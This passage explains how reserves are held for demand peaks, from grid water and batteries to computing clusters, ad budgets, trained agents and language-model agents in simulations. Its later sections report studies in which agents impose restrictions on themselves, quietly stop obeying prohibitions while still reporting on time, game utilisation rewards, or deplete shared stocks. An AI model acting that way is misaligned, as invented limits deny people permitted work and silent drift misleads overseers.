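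Even this rule can hold back too much water, because it is based on the risk of physical shortage, and high prices can do serious damage long before that risk becomes large. In August 2024, low lakes and a gas shortage pushed wholesale electricity prices above NZ$800 per MWh at times. A methanol producer stopped production so that power stations could use its gas, and a pulp company announced it would close two mills, blaming energy costs. The contingent water stayed in the lakes because storage had not fallen to the boundary. Rain then arrived, so some of that water could have been used to keep factories running. If the dry weather had lasted into the spring, the same water might have prevented power cuts to homes.

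### Refilling during a shortage

South Africa's power company, Eskom, had to refill its reserves while it was already short of power. Its pumped-storage stations run water downhill through turbines at peak demand and pump it back up when power is plentiful. It also has diesel turbines. Coal plants broke down so often in 2022 and 2023 that Eskom used both for many hours a day, and it repeatedly announced rotating power cuts to replenish the water and diesel. Some customers lost power at night, when there would otherwise have been enough, so that Eskom could refill the upper reservoirs for the next evening.

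Pumping loses about a quarter of the energy, so to get 1,000 MWh back in the evening, Eskom has to withhold about 1,330 MWh from customers at night. But the alternative may be a much larger cut at the peak, when people need power more, or no reserve at all when the next coal plant fails. The exchange is worthwhile if losing a MWh in the evening does twice as much harm as losing one at night. It isn't worthwhile if the harm is only a fifth greater, unless the stored water also protects the grid against collapse.

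Eskom's diesel reserve depended on money as well as fuel. In November 2022 the company said it had used up its diesel budget for a financial year that ran until the end of March. Even a full tank would have run out within days, and there was no money left in the budget to refill it, so the budget was the reserve to watch. Similarly, a power company on the Zambezi could do little with its unused allocation if the lake was empty.

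A manager should measure how much can be delivered through the whole peak, after allowing for limits on transmission lines, money for fuel and other commitments on the same stock. The longer the stock takes to refill, the earlier its use should slow. Texas can recharge its batteries the next sunny morning, while Kariba's managers have to act months before the lake looks low. But every reserve also needs a point at which people are allowed to use it. ERCOT's first proposal would have left charged batteries idle in an emergency, and New Zealand left water in its lakes while factories shut down.

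## How do computing clusters and budgets keep room for a peak?

A computing cluster is a large group of servers that share work. Its manager can't save unused server time for later the way a battery stores energy. Leaving a server idle at three in the afternoon does nothing for the users who arrive at nine the next morning. The manager instead has to keep the ability to get machines back in time for the peak. A machine that does other work until then is almost as good a reserve as an idle one.

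### Ways to keep machines available

The simplest method is to keep spare machines, which are ready at once. Suppose a cluster needs 1,400 servers for two hours a day and 1,000 for the rest. If the extra 400 sit idle for the other 22 hours, the cluster wastes 26% of its server-hours. *A Data-Driven Approach to Dynamically Adjust Resource Allocation for Compute Clusters* (Pace, Milios and colleagues, 2018) blames the low use of data centres on reserving for the peak.

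An advance reservation limits the waste to the hours around the peak. Suppose the manager books 400 servers from nine to eleven. The scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines, then won't start any job on those servers that would run past nine. At six o'clock it can still start a two-hour job there, but not a four-hour one. This works well if the manager knows when the peak will start and roughly how long each job takes.

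Priority classes determine which requests wait when there isn't enough capacity for all of them. *Serving Models, Fast and Slow* (Jaiswal, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes the requests for AI models that Microsoft's cloud receives. Chatbot users expect an answer within seconds, while a company that wants its documents summarised overnight can wait for hours. The paper proposes a system, SageServe, that queues the overnight work until the machines have room. After ten hours, that work gets the same priority as a chatbot request. Postponing work therefore helps only if the peak ends before the postponed work becomes urgent.

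Interruptible jobs, like the airline's callable seats, use the reserve until the manager recalls it. Cloud companies rent out idle machines cheaply as "spot" capacity, on condition that they can take them back at short notice. An interrupted job loses the work it has done since it last saved its progress. If it saves every half hour, it loses about 15 minutes of work on average, which is little compared with what it can do on a machine that would otherwise be idle all day.

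### How much has to be free already?

Recalling a machine takes time, and demand keeps rising in the meantime. The room that must already be free is

free room = growth in demand per minute × minutes needed to recall a machine.

Suppose urgent work occupies 1,000 servers, demand rises by 2% of that each minute, and recalling a server takes 10 minutes. Demand will grow by 200 servers before the first recalled server is ready, so the cluster must already have free servers equal to about 20% of the present load. If the 2% growth compounds, it needs about 22%.

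A manager with 1,400 servers, 400 of them spare, could therefore keep 200 free and fill the other 200 with interruptible jobs. If the manager fills all 400, the cluster falls short as soon as demand starts to rise. The shortfall reaches 200 servers after ten minutes and lasts until the recalled servers become available.

Jaiswal and colleagues give typical recall times for machines that run AI models. The table applies them to the same 1,000 servers.

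| Recall | Time | Servers that must already be free |
|---|---|---|
| Spot machine with the right model loaded, median | 1 minute | 20 |
| The same, slowest case | 5 minutes | 100 |
| Machine that has to load a different model | 10 minutes | 200 |

Half of recalls take longer than the median, so a manager who keeps only 20 servers free will often run short. Loading a model from another region takes about two hours, which is too slow for any sudden rise in demand. But a manager who knows which model will be busy can copy it the night before.

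A reserve for a known peak only has to exist around the peak. Keeping 200 servers idle all day uses 4,800 server-hours. If demand always starts to rise within 15 minutes of nine o'clock, the manager can start recalling the servers at 8:35 and have them free by 8:45. If demand then rises at nine, they will have been idle for only 50 server-hours.

### Promising more than exists

Customers usually ask for more capacity than they use. Overcommitment means promising them more in total than the cluster has, expecting that they won't all need their maximum at once.

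Suppose 100 jobs are each entitled to 10 processor cores. Each job uses all 10 for a tenth of the time and only 2 otherwise. The cluster would need 1,000 cores to give every job its full entitlement at once. But if the jobs peak independently, their total use averages 280 cores with a standard deviation of 24. A cluster with 352 cores, three standard deviations above the average, would run short only about 0.2% of the time.

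Real savings tend to be smaller. In *Overcommitment in Cloud Services* (2017), a set of jobs needed just over 54 machines without overcommitment. Accepting a 0.1% risk of overload reduced this to 52 under one assumption about how usage varies, and to 48 under another. Google was already overcommitting its own machines. According to *Cost-Efficient Orchestration of Containers in Clouds* (2018), its cluster manager, Borg, predicted how much of its entitlement each job would use and ran lower-priority tasks on the rest.

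Bashir, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *Take it to the Limit*, worked out how far Google could safely go. They began with an ideal they called the peak oracle, which knows the future use of every task on a machine:

future peak at time τ = the largest total use at any time t ≥ τ.

A new task fits on a machine if the future peak in the machine's total demand, with that task included, stays within its capacity. No safe policy can pack a machine more tightly than this. The test uses total demand because tasks peak at different times. In Google's data, the sum of the tasks' individual peaks was typically almost 50% higher than the machines' actual peak.

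No manager knows the peak in advance, so Bashir and colleagues tested rules that estimate it from past use. Borg's existing rule set the estimate at a fixed share of the tasks' combined entitlement. One alternative adds up a high percentile of each task's recent use. Another adds a few standard deviations to the machine's average total use, which is the same formula as the protection level for a battery with normally distributed need. The best rule in simulation used the higher of these two estimates.

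Google then tried that rule for a month on about 12,000 machines and compared them with another 12,000 under the existing rule, which its engineers had tuned for years. The existing rule freed a little over 10% of extra capacity, and the new one more than 16%. The machines under the new rule did about 6% more work, yet their tasks spent less time waiting for a processor, because the rule put less work on the busiest machines and more on the quiet ones. The evidence is strong because Google chose the machines at random and used live traffic. The result applies to processor time, where a shortage slows tasks down, whereas a shortage of memory can force the system to stop them.

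This kind of prediction can miss a known peak. Google's rule used only the last ten hours of each task's use, so its data didn't cover a sale that happens once a year. A sale also makes customers' demand peak at the same time. If half of the 100 jobs in the example peak together, they need 600 cores, but the cluster has 352. Assuming that jobs peak independently is the same error as treating power stations on one gas pipeline as independent. Methods that use patterns over time, such as *Coach* (2025), can help with a busy hour that recurs every day. For a rare event, the manager has to reduce the overcommitment in advance, even though recent use gives no reason to.

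### Forecasting demand for AI models

Many clusters add machines only when the existing ones are nearly full. Jaiswal and colleagues show why this works badly for AI models. In their illustration, demand reaches the cluster's limit at minute 15, but a new copy of the model takes five minutes to start, so users wait until minute 20. Adding machines at a lower level of use avoids the delay, but then a brief burst of traffic can start machines that nobody needs.

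SageServe instead forecasts demand every hour. It plans for the highest load expected in the next hour, adds a buffer, and calculates how many copies of each model to run in each region. The researchers tested it in a simulator on Microsoft's real traffic from November 2024, with four models and three US regions. On a busy day for one of the models, they compared three ways of following the plan with a method that only reacts to current load:

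- Moving to the planned number of machines immediately used 24.8% fewer machine-hours, but responses became slightly slower because the system removed machines too early.
- Waiting until the load really rose or fell before moving towards the plan saved 18.2% without that problem.
- The third version also waited, but it could go beyond the plan late in the hour if the forecast turned out to be badly wrong. It saved 22.8%.

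When the researchers multiplied traffic by eight without warning, the third version recovered fastest. But it adds machines beyond the plan only if traffic is at least five times the forecast. At three times the forecast, the cluster would stay at its planned size until the next hourly forecast, even though users would already be waiting. A manager who expects a launch or a deadline should add it to the forecast by hand.

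### Rationing at busy hours

Recall and overcommitment don't help once urgent work fills every machine. A provider that can't get more machines quickly then has to limit use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this openly in spring 2026.

According to Anthropic's *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026), subscribers could use twice as much in each five-hour session from 13 to 28 March, except between 5 and 11 am Pacific time on weekdays. Those hours are the morning on the US east coast and the afternoon in much of Europe. On 26 March, Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic engineer, announced that free, Pro and Max users would now reach their session limits faster during the same hours. He gave the reason as "to manage growing demand for Claude" in a post that TechRadar's *Claude is limiting usage more aggressively during peak hours* (2026) reproduces. He expected about 7% of users to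 reach limits they would not have reached before, and advised them to move heavy background jobs to quieter hours.

Weekly limits stayed the same, so subscribers could still do as much work over the week, but less of it when the machines were busiest. This barely disrupts a background job, but it is much harder on somebody whose working day falls within the restricted hours.

The limits probably did not remove the strain. In April, Anthropic wrote that rapid growth had affected reliability and performance, "especially during peak hours". Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) reports that on 6 May Anthropic announced a deal for all the capacity of a SpaceX data centre. Anthropic expected more than 300 MW within the month and immediately ended the peak-hour reduction for Pro and Max users of Claude Code, its programming tool, after about six weeks.

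The Chinese company DeepSeek rationed by price. The Next Web's *DeepSeek breaks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surge pricing* (2026) reported a plan to charge double in two daily windows, the first from 9 am to noon. DeepSeek (2026) introduced the peak rates on 16 August, with off-peak use at half price. According to Fortune (2026), a million output tokens, the small pieces of text that models produce, now cost $1.32 at peak times. That was more than four times the old rate, so even off-peak users paid more than twice as much as before. Peak pricing lets customers decide which work is worth doing at peak times, while a quota limits trivial and vital requests alike. But customers with little money may be unable to pay for vital requests.

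### Pacing a budget

Unlike unused server-hours, unspent money can be used later. Advertisers have the most developed methods for spending a budget gradually. *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (Chen, 2025) describes a campaign with $1,000 to spend between two dates. Each time a suitable person opens the website, an automatic auction decides which advertisement to show. Without some control on spending, the campaign could win auctions all morning and have no money left for the afternoon.

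Budget pacing keeps an ad campaign from running out of money before the peak. One method, throttling, enters the campaign in only a fraction of the auctions. Another compares spending with a target for each short interval, perhaps 15 minutes, then lowers bids if spending is above the target and raises them if it is below. The target can follow the number of people online, so if 8% of the day's visitors come between noon and one o'clock, the campaign aims to spend 8% of the day's budget in that hour. Other algorithms learn how much a dollar is worth if saved for later, and spend it only when it buys more value than that.

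Computer scientists study the general problem as "bandits with knapsacks". A bandit problem, named after slot machines, is a choice between options whose payoffs the player can learn only by trying them. In the version with knapsacks, each choice also uses up a limited resource, as *Non-stationary Bandits with Knapsacks* (2022) explains. If choosing option a in round t brings reward r_t(a) and costs c_t(a), the learner tries to

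maximise the sum of r_t(a_t), while the sum of c_t(a_t) stays within the budget B.

Once the budget runs out, the learner can't act in the remaining rounds, so it earns nothing. It also stops learning, because it sees the results only of actions it tries. A bad choice in an ordinary bandit problem reduces only that round's reward, but with a budget it can also rule out a better choice later. If an advertising campaign runs out of money before a sale, it earns nothing from the sale, and the advertiser doesn't learn what advertising during it would have been worth.

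If conditions stay the same from round to round, the learner can work out which option earns the most per unit of budget and spend at a steady rate. If they change unpredictably, it faces a dilemma that *Optimally Pacing Budget Spending and Learning* (Braverman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls "spend-or-save". Suppose the learner has 50 units to spend over 100 rounds, at most one per round. A unit earns 0.5 in the first half. In the second half it will earn either 1 or nothing, and the learner can't tell which.

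Let x be the amount the learner spends in the first half. If later units earn 1, the best possible total is 50 and the learner gets 50 − 0.5x, a loss of 0.5x. If later units earn nothing, the best total is 25 and the learner gets 0.5x, a loss of 25 − 0.5x. Spending 25 makes both losses 12.5, and any other amount makes one of them larger. With 1,000 rounds and a budget of 500, the unavoidable loss is 125. The loss per round is the same in a longer problem because the learner can't tell from the first half what later units will earn.

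### Why even spending fails before a known peak

Knowing about a peak in advance removes much of this dilemma, but only if the spending plan accounts for it. Suppose a shop has $10,000 to spend on advertising over ten days, with a sale on the last day. Each dollar brings in $2 on an ordinary day and $5 during the sale. The shop can usefully spend up to $5,500 during the sale.

| Plan | Spent before the sale | Spent during the sale | Brings in |
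|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 a day until the money runs out | $10,000 | $0 | $20,000 |
| $1,000 every day | $9,000 | $1,000 | $23,000 |
| Hold everything for the sale | $0 | $5,500 | $27,500 |
| $500 a day, then $5,500 | $4,500 | $5,500 | $36,500 |

Spending evenly keeps the budget from running out early, but it brings in only 15% more than spending everything in the first five days. Holding everything does better, but it leaves $4,500 unspent that could have brought in $9,000. The loss is smaller if the shop can keep that money for next month. A language-model agent running a simulated firm faces much the same choice with its cash.

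An automatic controller that aims for even spending can make things worse. If a quiet week leaves spending below the target, the controller raises its bids to catch up and uses money the shop should have kept for the sale. When the sale starts and spending jumps, it lowers its bids just when each dollar is worth most. A target based on visitor numbers helps only partly, because each visitor may also be more likely to buy during the sale.

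*Plan-Driven Adaptive Bidding for First-Price Auctions with Budget Constraints under Nonstationarity* (Wang and Jiang, 2025) studies this loss in auctions where the winner pays its own bid. If the plan is to spend evenly, the paper's guarantee weakens as the value of advertising varies more between periods. *Adaptive Bidding Policies for First-Price Auctions with Budget Constraints under Non-stationarity* (2026) finds that a plan based on a forecast can reduce the harm from this variation. The advantage depends on a good forecast, since a plan that puts the sale in the wrong week could do worse than even spending.

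The plan can be flexible. *No-Regret Learning Under Adversarial Resource Constraints* (2025) defines a spending plan as the expected amount available in each round, and allows the learner to depart from it as long as it stays within the total budget. The shop could then spend $700 on an unexpectedly good Tuesday and spend less later in the week.

Braverman and colleagues show how much a roughly correct spending plan helps. They compare the learner with a set of candidate strategies, and define D as the largest gap at any point between a candidate's total spending so far and the plan's. If the learner sees each round's rewards and costs before choosing, its loss against the best candidate grows in proportion to D, however many rounds there are. If it sees them only afterwards, it also loses an amount that grows with the square root of the number of rounds. No algorithm can improve on these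 results by more than a constant factor.

In the 100-round example, one strategy spends all 50 units before halfway and the other spends them all afterwards. At halfway, their total spending differs by 50 units, so any plan must be at least 25 units away from one of them. If the learner instead knows that the good period starts in either round 50 or round 55, and each strategy spends one unit a round from its start, the totals never differ by more than 5 units. A plan halfway between them is then at most 2.5 units from either. An approximate date is therefore enough to avoid most of the loss, provided the learner still has its money when the date arrives.

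## Why would a trained agent spend a reserve it will need?

Knowing the date of a peak helps an agent only if its training gives it a reason to save. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator. Each action earns a reward, a number such as the money from a sale, and training adjusts the agent to increase the total.

A trained agent may empty a battery before the peak because its reward function is wrong, or because it does a poor job of maximizing the right one. A designer can tell which by using the agent's reward function to score a plan that saves the charge for the peak. If that plan scores lower than the agent's behavior, the reward function is wrong, and more training will only make the agent better at spending early. If the plan scores higher, the agent may need more training, better information or an easier way to learn.

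### Discounting

Most agents give less weight to later rewards. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k, where γ is the discount factor, a number below one. This keeps the weighted total finite in a task with no end.

Suppose a battery agent acts every five minutes with a discount factor of 0.99. A day is 288 steps, and 0.99^288 is about 0.055, so a loss 24 hours away counts for about 5.5% of its size. If a unit of energy is worth $50 now and $500 at tomorrow's peak, the agent values waiting at only about $28, so it sells now even if the peak is certain. For a loss a day away to count for half its size, the discount factor has to be about 0.9976. Even then, a loss a week away counts for less than 1%.

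With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that values spending at the peak ten times as much as spending now starts to save only about 19 hours before the peak. That does little harm if the battery can recharge cheaply in those 19 hours, but a reservoir that takes months to fill will already be low by then.

The same discount factor can make an agent patient or short-sighted, depending on how often the agent acts. The table shows how much weight the agent gives to a loss 24 hours away.

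| Discount factor | Five-minute steps | 15-minute steps | Hourly steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 5.5% | 38% | 79% |
| 0.9976 | 50% | 79% | 94% |
| 0.999 | 75% | 91% | 98% |

A designer who switches from hourly to five-minute decisions but leaves the discount factor at 0.99 has changed the objective, perhaps without noticing. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) adjusts the factor to the length of the step to prevent this "unfair shortsightedness". In this example, the adjusted factor would be about 0.9992.

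But a higher factor makes learning harder. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) points out that with shorter steps, more actions could have caused a given result. If a battery runs empty at the peak, any of the previous 288 actions may be the cause.

Valuing future rewards highly doesn't by itself make a good agent either. *Comparative Evaluation of MILP, MPC, and Reinforcement Learning for Commercial Battery Dispatch* (Hussain, Samar and colleagues, 2026) describes a reinforcement learning agent trained to control a battery using a year of data from a commercial building in Portugal. The agent acted every 15 minutes with a discount factor of 0.999, so a reward one day later counted 91% as much as an immediate one. Electricity was expensive at the same hours every day, and the agent received the time of day as an input. It still raised the annual bill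 by €1,284 compared with having no battery. A simple planner that assumed each day would be like the one before saved €7,675, or 99.2% of what perfect foresight would have saved.

The agent would have scored higher under its own reward by leaving the battery alone, so it had the right objective but pursued it badly. Hussain and colleagues partly blame the reward for leaving out the value of saving energy for expensive hours. That explanation is weak, because the reward already includes the cost of those hours when they come, and the discount factor barely reduces it. Their other explanations, that the agent had too little training and no forecast of demand or sunshine, are more plausible.

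Short-sightedness also matters less when there is plenty to spend. *When Should Agents Check External State?* (2026) compared a short-sighted policy with a forward-looking one, each with a fixed number of queries for a week. With about ten queries, the short-sighted policy used 64% of them in the first quarter of the week and the forward-looking policy used 41%, but their accuracy differed only slightly. With the two largest budgets, the policies were identical. In *Stochastic Optimal Control Problems for the Cost-Optimal Management of a Standalone Microgrid* (2025), changing the discount rate left 86–93% of the best first actions the same, even though the weight given to a cost one day ahead ranged from 100% to 9%.

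### Episodes that end before the peak

Designers usually divide training into episodes and reset the simulator after each one. If an episode ends before the peak, the agent loses no reward by emptying the battery.

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes an example in a simulated one-legged robot rewarded for moving forward. An agent that knew how much time was left learned to throw itself forward at the end and fall over, which the paper calls a "photo finish". That is the right way to get as far as possible in a fixed time, but the robot can't carry on afterwards.

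Battery agents can also learn to spend their whole reserve. *Reinforcement learning based demand charge minimization using energy storage* (2024) trains agents on single days that start at midnight with an empty battery, and treats ending the day empty as optimal. In *Bridging Artificial Intelligence and Power Systems Education Using a Hands-On Executable Framework* (2026), a teaching example, an agent trained on one 24-hour profile cut the day's cost by 5.9% and ended with its 60 kWh battery empty. Ending empty is correct for a single day's bill, but if the next morning is cold and electricity is expensive, the agent will have nothing left to sell.

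To fix this, Pardo and colleagues add the agent's own estimate of future rewards when the time limit interrupts an episode. This estimate serves as a learned terminal value. With this change, an agent trained in 200-step episodes kept the robot hopping for at least a million steps. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the method as standard practice.

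The estimate's accuracy depends on the agent's experience. If every episode starts at midnight with an empty battery, the agent never learns how much a full battery at midnight would earn. Hussain and colleagues avoided this by starting their simulation at random levels of charge. An agent can also save too much, because energy left over when a task really does end is wasted.

### Peaks too rare to learn from

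Suppose a severe peak has a one-in-ten chance of happening in any year, and the designer has three years of data. The chance that the data include no such peak is 73%. If they include none, an agent trained on them will correctly learn that a large reserve is never worth holding, and changing the discount factor won't alter that. Adding a warning of the next peak as an input won't help either, because the agent has never had to respond to one.

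*Extreme Event Aware (η-) Learning* (2025) notes that even methods that seek out informative data usually assume a few extreme events to start from. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) lists rare events among the obstacles to using reinforcement learning agents widely on power grids.

An agent can fail to learn even when the peak comes every week. In *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?*, Zhao, Gammulle and Fernando (2026) trained an agent to run a chilled-water tank for an office building in Brisbane. The building's electricity bill included a charge for the electricity it used and another based on its single highest hour of use each week.

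| Method | Weekly cost (AUD) | Highest hour (kW) |
|---|---|---|
| No tank | 3,727 | 279 |
| Tuned rule that limits the peak | 3,492 | 209 |
| Trained agent | 3,437 | 275 |
| Perfect foresight | 3,077 | 236 |

Among the methods without foresight, the agent had the lowest cost because it learned to cool water at midday, when solar power made electricity cheap. But it hardly reduced the peak. Its peak was 66 kW higher than the rule's, which costs about AUD 300 a week at the building's tariff. After training for 100,000 hourly steps, or about 600 weeks, the agent still had not linked its earlier decisions to the one hour that set the charge. The rule probably cut the peak too much, since the schedule with perfect foresight accepted a higher peak in return for cheaper electricity. The agent's result is fragile, because a second training run saved only 4.0%, compared with 7.8% in the first.

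The size of the penalty for a new peak matters when peaks are rare. Suppose a new peak exceeds the previous one by a tenth of the battery's maximum power. A penalty proportional to the excess is 0.1, while a squared penalty is 0.01. *Battery Energy Storage Sizing in PV Ramp-Rate Smoothing* (2026) uses a proportional penalty because the agent would learn almost nothing about moderate peaks from a squared one.

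*Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (Stappert, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest experiment on an agent that uses up a reserve too soon. The agent had to keep a company's electricity use below a limit for a day by switching off the air conditioning up to three times, for 15 minutes each. Its only reward came at the end of the day, 1 for success and −1 for failure. After a million training steps, it failed all 100 tests, even with perfect forecasts.

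The agent probably never succeeded in training either. If an untrained agent chooses at random between "on" and "off" every 15 minutes, it uses up its three switch-offs in an hour and a half on average. If the first peak comes ten hours into the day, the chance that it still has all three is less than one in a trillion, and a million steps cover only about 10,400 days. An agent can't learn from a reward that is −1 every day whatever it does. When Stappert and colleagues blocked switch-offs at times of low forecast demand, the agent passed every test with perfect forecasts, so the reward was already correct.

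### Rewards that treat an idle reserve as waste

Some reward functions are maximised by spending the reserve early. The cluster of 1,400 servers, for example, needs only 1,000 outside its two-hour peak. An agent rewarded for utilisation can raise it from 71% to 100% by filling the other 400 with low-value jobs. If those jobs are still running at the peak, urgent requests have to wait, but the agent's reward doesn't fall because utilisation is still 100%.

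Under the newsvendor rule, an agent penalized for leftovers but not for shortages has an underage cost of zero, so its best reserve is also zero. An agent penalized only for shortages should hold everything, however little the reserve is likely to help.

Profit is a better reward because energy usually sells for more at the peak, but it doesn't include the harm to customers who lose power. It can also conflict with a requirement to keep a reserve. In *Learning Reachability of Energy Storage Arbitrage* (2025), a battery had to reach a target charge by the last hour of the day. The method that ignored the penalty for missing the target made more profit, so an owner comparing methods on profit alone would choose the wrong one.

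The timing of a reward matters as well as its total. *Energy Storage Arbitrage in Real-Time Markets via Reinforcement Learning* (2017) found that a plain profit reward makes an agent reluctant to charge, because charging costs money at once and the income comes later. It did better with a reward that compares each price with an average. Suppose the average is $50 and the agent buys a unit at $20 and sells it at $80. Ignoring energy losses, the two rewards give the same total:

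plain profit: −20 + 80 = 60

compared with the average: (50 − 20) + (80 − 50) = 60.

The second reward credits the agent as soon as it stores cheap energy. It also discourages selling at $40, which scores −10 instead of the 40 it would score under plain profit. So a designer can sometimes help an agent to save without changing what it should ultimately do.

*Arbitrage of Energy Storage in Electricity Markets with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2019) instead subtracts the cost of the stored energy from the agent's income when it sells. This gives stored energy a value, but one based on its past price rather than its future price. If the agent sells energy for $50 that cost $20, it still makes a profit, even if the energy would fetch $500 that evening.

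An owner's attitude to risk can also lead an agent to spend a reserve it will need. In *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent managed a home battery where the best time to sell was around 4 pm. When its objective favoured large gains, the agent sold aggressively at high prices and risked having to buy the energy back later. The risk-neutral version had the best average result.

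### Losing track of the plan

A language model usually gets its objective from written instructions, so it can respond to a warning about a peak that never appeared in its training. But it has to keep following those instructions for hundreds of steps. If an agent follows its plan correctly at 99% of steps and its errors are independent, its chance of completing 288 steps without an error is 0.99^288, or about 5.5%. The same calculation discounts a reward 288 steps away when the discount factor is 0.99. A single error may not matter if the agent can refill the reserve.

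*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested models on carrying out a plan they already knew. Without writing out its reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed within four steps, while R1, a version that reasons first, managed more than 100. Models can also have trouble with exact limits, even in a single step. In *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers* (2026), models often came close to the best way to divide a budget but could not reliably stay within it. The stronger of the two models handled larger problems before failing.

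Instructions to hold a reserve are often prohibitions, such as "never let the charge fall below 20%". *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) found that models break prohibitions more often as a conversation gets longer, but keep following instructions that require an action. The difference was significant in three of four models and absent in Gemma 4 31B. An operator might therefore receive every status report on time from an agent that has stopped protecting its reserve. A limit can also be lost when one agent gives work to another without mentioning the limit, which is part of what *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) calls constraint drift.

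*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested how two small models from 2024 managed simple quantities over 100 steps. In one task, each model harvested a resource that grew back faster when more of it was left, up to a maximum of 20 units. Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much, which slowed the regrowth. In one run, GPT-4o mini let the stock reach 20, then repeated harvests of 2, 3 and 4 units. By the simulation's formula, it could have taken 5 units at every step and kept the stock full, so it gave up 40% of the possible harvest.

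In another task, the models had to keep two quantities close to a target of 100. GPT-4o mini managed this for about 40 steps in one run, then kept adding to one quantity until it was more than 200 above the target. In another run, one quantity ended almost 11,000 above the target. Both models mostly succeeded when there was only one quantity.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have started to copy their own recent actions instead of following the instructions. The models had not run out of memory, since they had room for far more text and received the current quantities at every step. The objective was also right, since stopping would have earned more reward. But the researchers ran only ten trials per model and selected examples to illustrate the failures, so their results don't show how common these failures are in newer models.

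Long-running assistants may have bigger problems than losing track of their tasks. In *OptionWorld* (2026), which tested six systems, missing information accounted for 30.2% of the problems, restrictions that the agents imposed on themselves for 18.9%, and errors in recording or updating the state of a task for 6.4%. An agent that invents restrictions could also refuse to release a reserve when people need it.

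### When several agents share a reserve

An agent that saves from a shared stock may only be leaving more for the others. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five language-model agents fish in a lake where the remaining stock doubles each round, up to the lake's capacity. A fish left in the water can become two, but if the agents share those two equally, each gets only 0.4 of a fish. An agent that counts only its own catch should therefore take the fish now, although the group would do better to wait. Training the agent further to maximize its own catch would make the problem worse.

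Language models don't always behave this way. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), four agents with equal power kept a shared pool of money near its capacity. When some agents had more power than others, the pool collapsed earlier and more often. Each condition had only five runs per model. Weaker models can exhaust a shared resource even when the agents have equal power. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), which introduced this kind of test, some open-weight models never kept a shared fishery going.

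Most of these games have no known peak, so the agents only need to find a catch they can repeat. One version of the fishing game is closer to holding a reserve. The lake's capacity falls from 100 to 65, which reduces the sustainable catch from 50 to 32.5. The five agents together need 35 each round, so they can all survive only by saving some of the early surplus. Average supply exactly equals what they need, so any early waste causes a shortage later.

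### Stretched systems

Organisations can use up a reserve in much the same way. David Woods, who studies how complex systems cope with surprises, claims that people will stretch a system to use any capacity an improvement frees. If a better forecast lets a grid operator manage with 3 GW of reserve instead of 4 GW, somebody will soon use the spare gigawatt for something else. Resilience Foundations' *Video 7 The Laws of Fluency and Stretched Systems* presents this as a law and warns that such adaptations can make a system brittle if nobody manages them. In a passage quoted in *dealing with new kinds of trouble* (2021), Woods describes brittleness as a sudden collapse when events push a system beyond what it can handle.

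The claim is plausible because extra output shows up in every month's results, while the benefit of a margin shows up only in a crisis. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's output, like an agent whose episode ends in December, isn't rewarded for saving a reserve for next year. According to *There is no escape from the adaptive universe* (2020), Woods's wider theory assumes that resources are always finite and that change never stops. These assumptions explain why people compete for spare capacity, but they don't prove that people will always use it up.

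The cases described earlier are mixed. Google filled much of the capacity it freed with extra work, as Woods would expect. But Texas stopped needing summer conservation appeals as its battery fleet grew, and California's reservoir operators held back too much water. These examples suggest that the pressure to use up spare capacity is common, but not that it always wins out, as a law would require. A proper test would measure the margins of many organisations before and after an improvement, with a time limit set in advance. Without that limit, any margin that survives could be counted as one that nobody has used yet.

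A better agent won't remove real pressure to spend a reserve. If an agent frees 200 servers and the company promises them to new customers, the reserve is gone before the agent has spent any of it.

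## How well do language-model agents keep reserves?

Most of the evidence on how language models manage reserves over long periods comes from simulated businesses, where a model makes every decision for months or years of simulated time. An agent that runs out of cash, equipment or staff in these simulations has usually failed to foresee the need, foreseen it but done nothing, or set something aside and then promised it to somebody else. A better forecast helps only with the first mistake. Researchers can rarely tell from the final score which mistake an agent made, so they also have to examine its decisions.

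### A lender runs out of cash

*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) put language models in charge of a simulated consumer lender's finances for 132 months. In the test, EnterpriseArena, the company starts with $15 million in cash and no debt. Each month the agent can take one action: close the books to get accurate accounts, ask for new funding, or do nothing. It can also make up to 20 inquiries a month, for example to check the cash balance or project future cash flow. If the cash balance falls below zero, the run ends with a score of zero.

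Investors and lenders may refuse a request for funding, and when they agree, the company receives 70–100% of the amount one to six months later. Suppose half of all requests succeed and the agent asks every month until one does. The money then arrives before the cash runs out in 35% of cases if the agent starts with three months of cash, 84% with six months, and more than 99% with twelve. In EnterpriseArena the chance of success also depends on the economy, so a company that waits until a downturn to ask does so when funding is hardest to get.

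Economic conditions worsen for the company around months 40 to 60, and most of the failed runs ended in that period. The table gives per-run averages for the two human experts who took the test and for six of the eleven models.

| Who ran the finances | Runs that survived | Money raised | Highest cash balance | Months with no action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 100% | $207M | $181M | 2% |
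| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | $92M | $100M | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | $62M | $54M | 83% |
| GLM-5 | 20% | $73M | $78M | 82% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | $31M | $56M | 70% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20% | $26M | $52M | 95% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | $2M | $39M | 99% |

Of the other five models, only Llama 3 8B ever survived, in one run out of five. Han and colleagues report an overall survival rate of 16%, but the rates they list for the eleven models average 19%. Without Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average is 16%.

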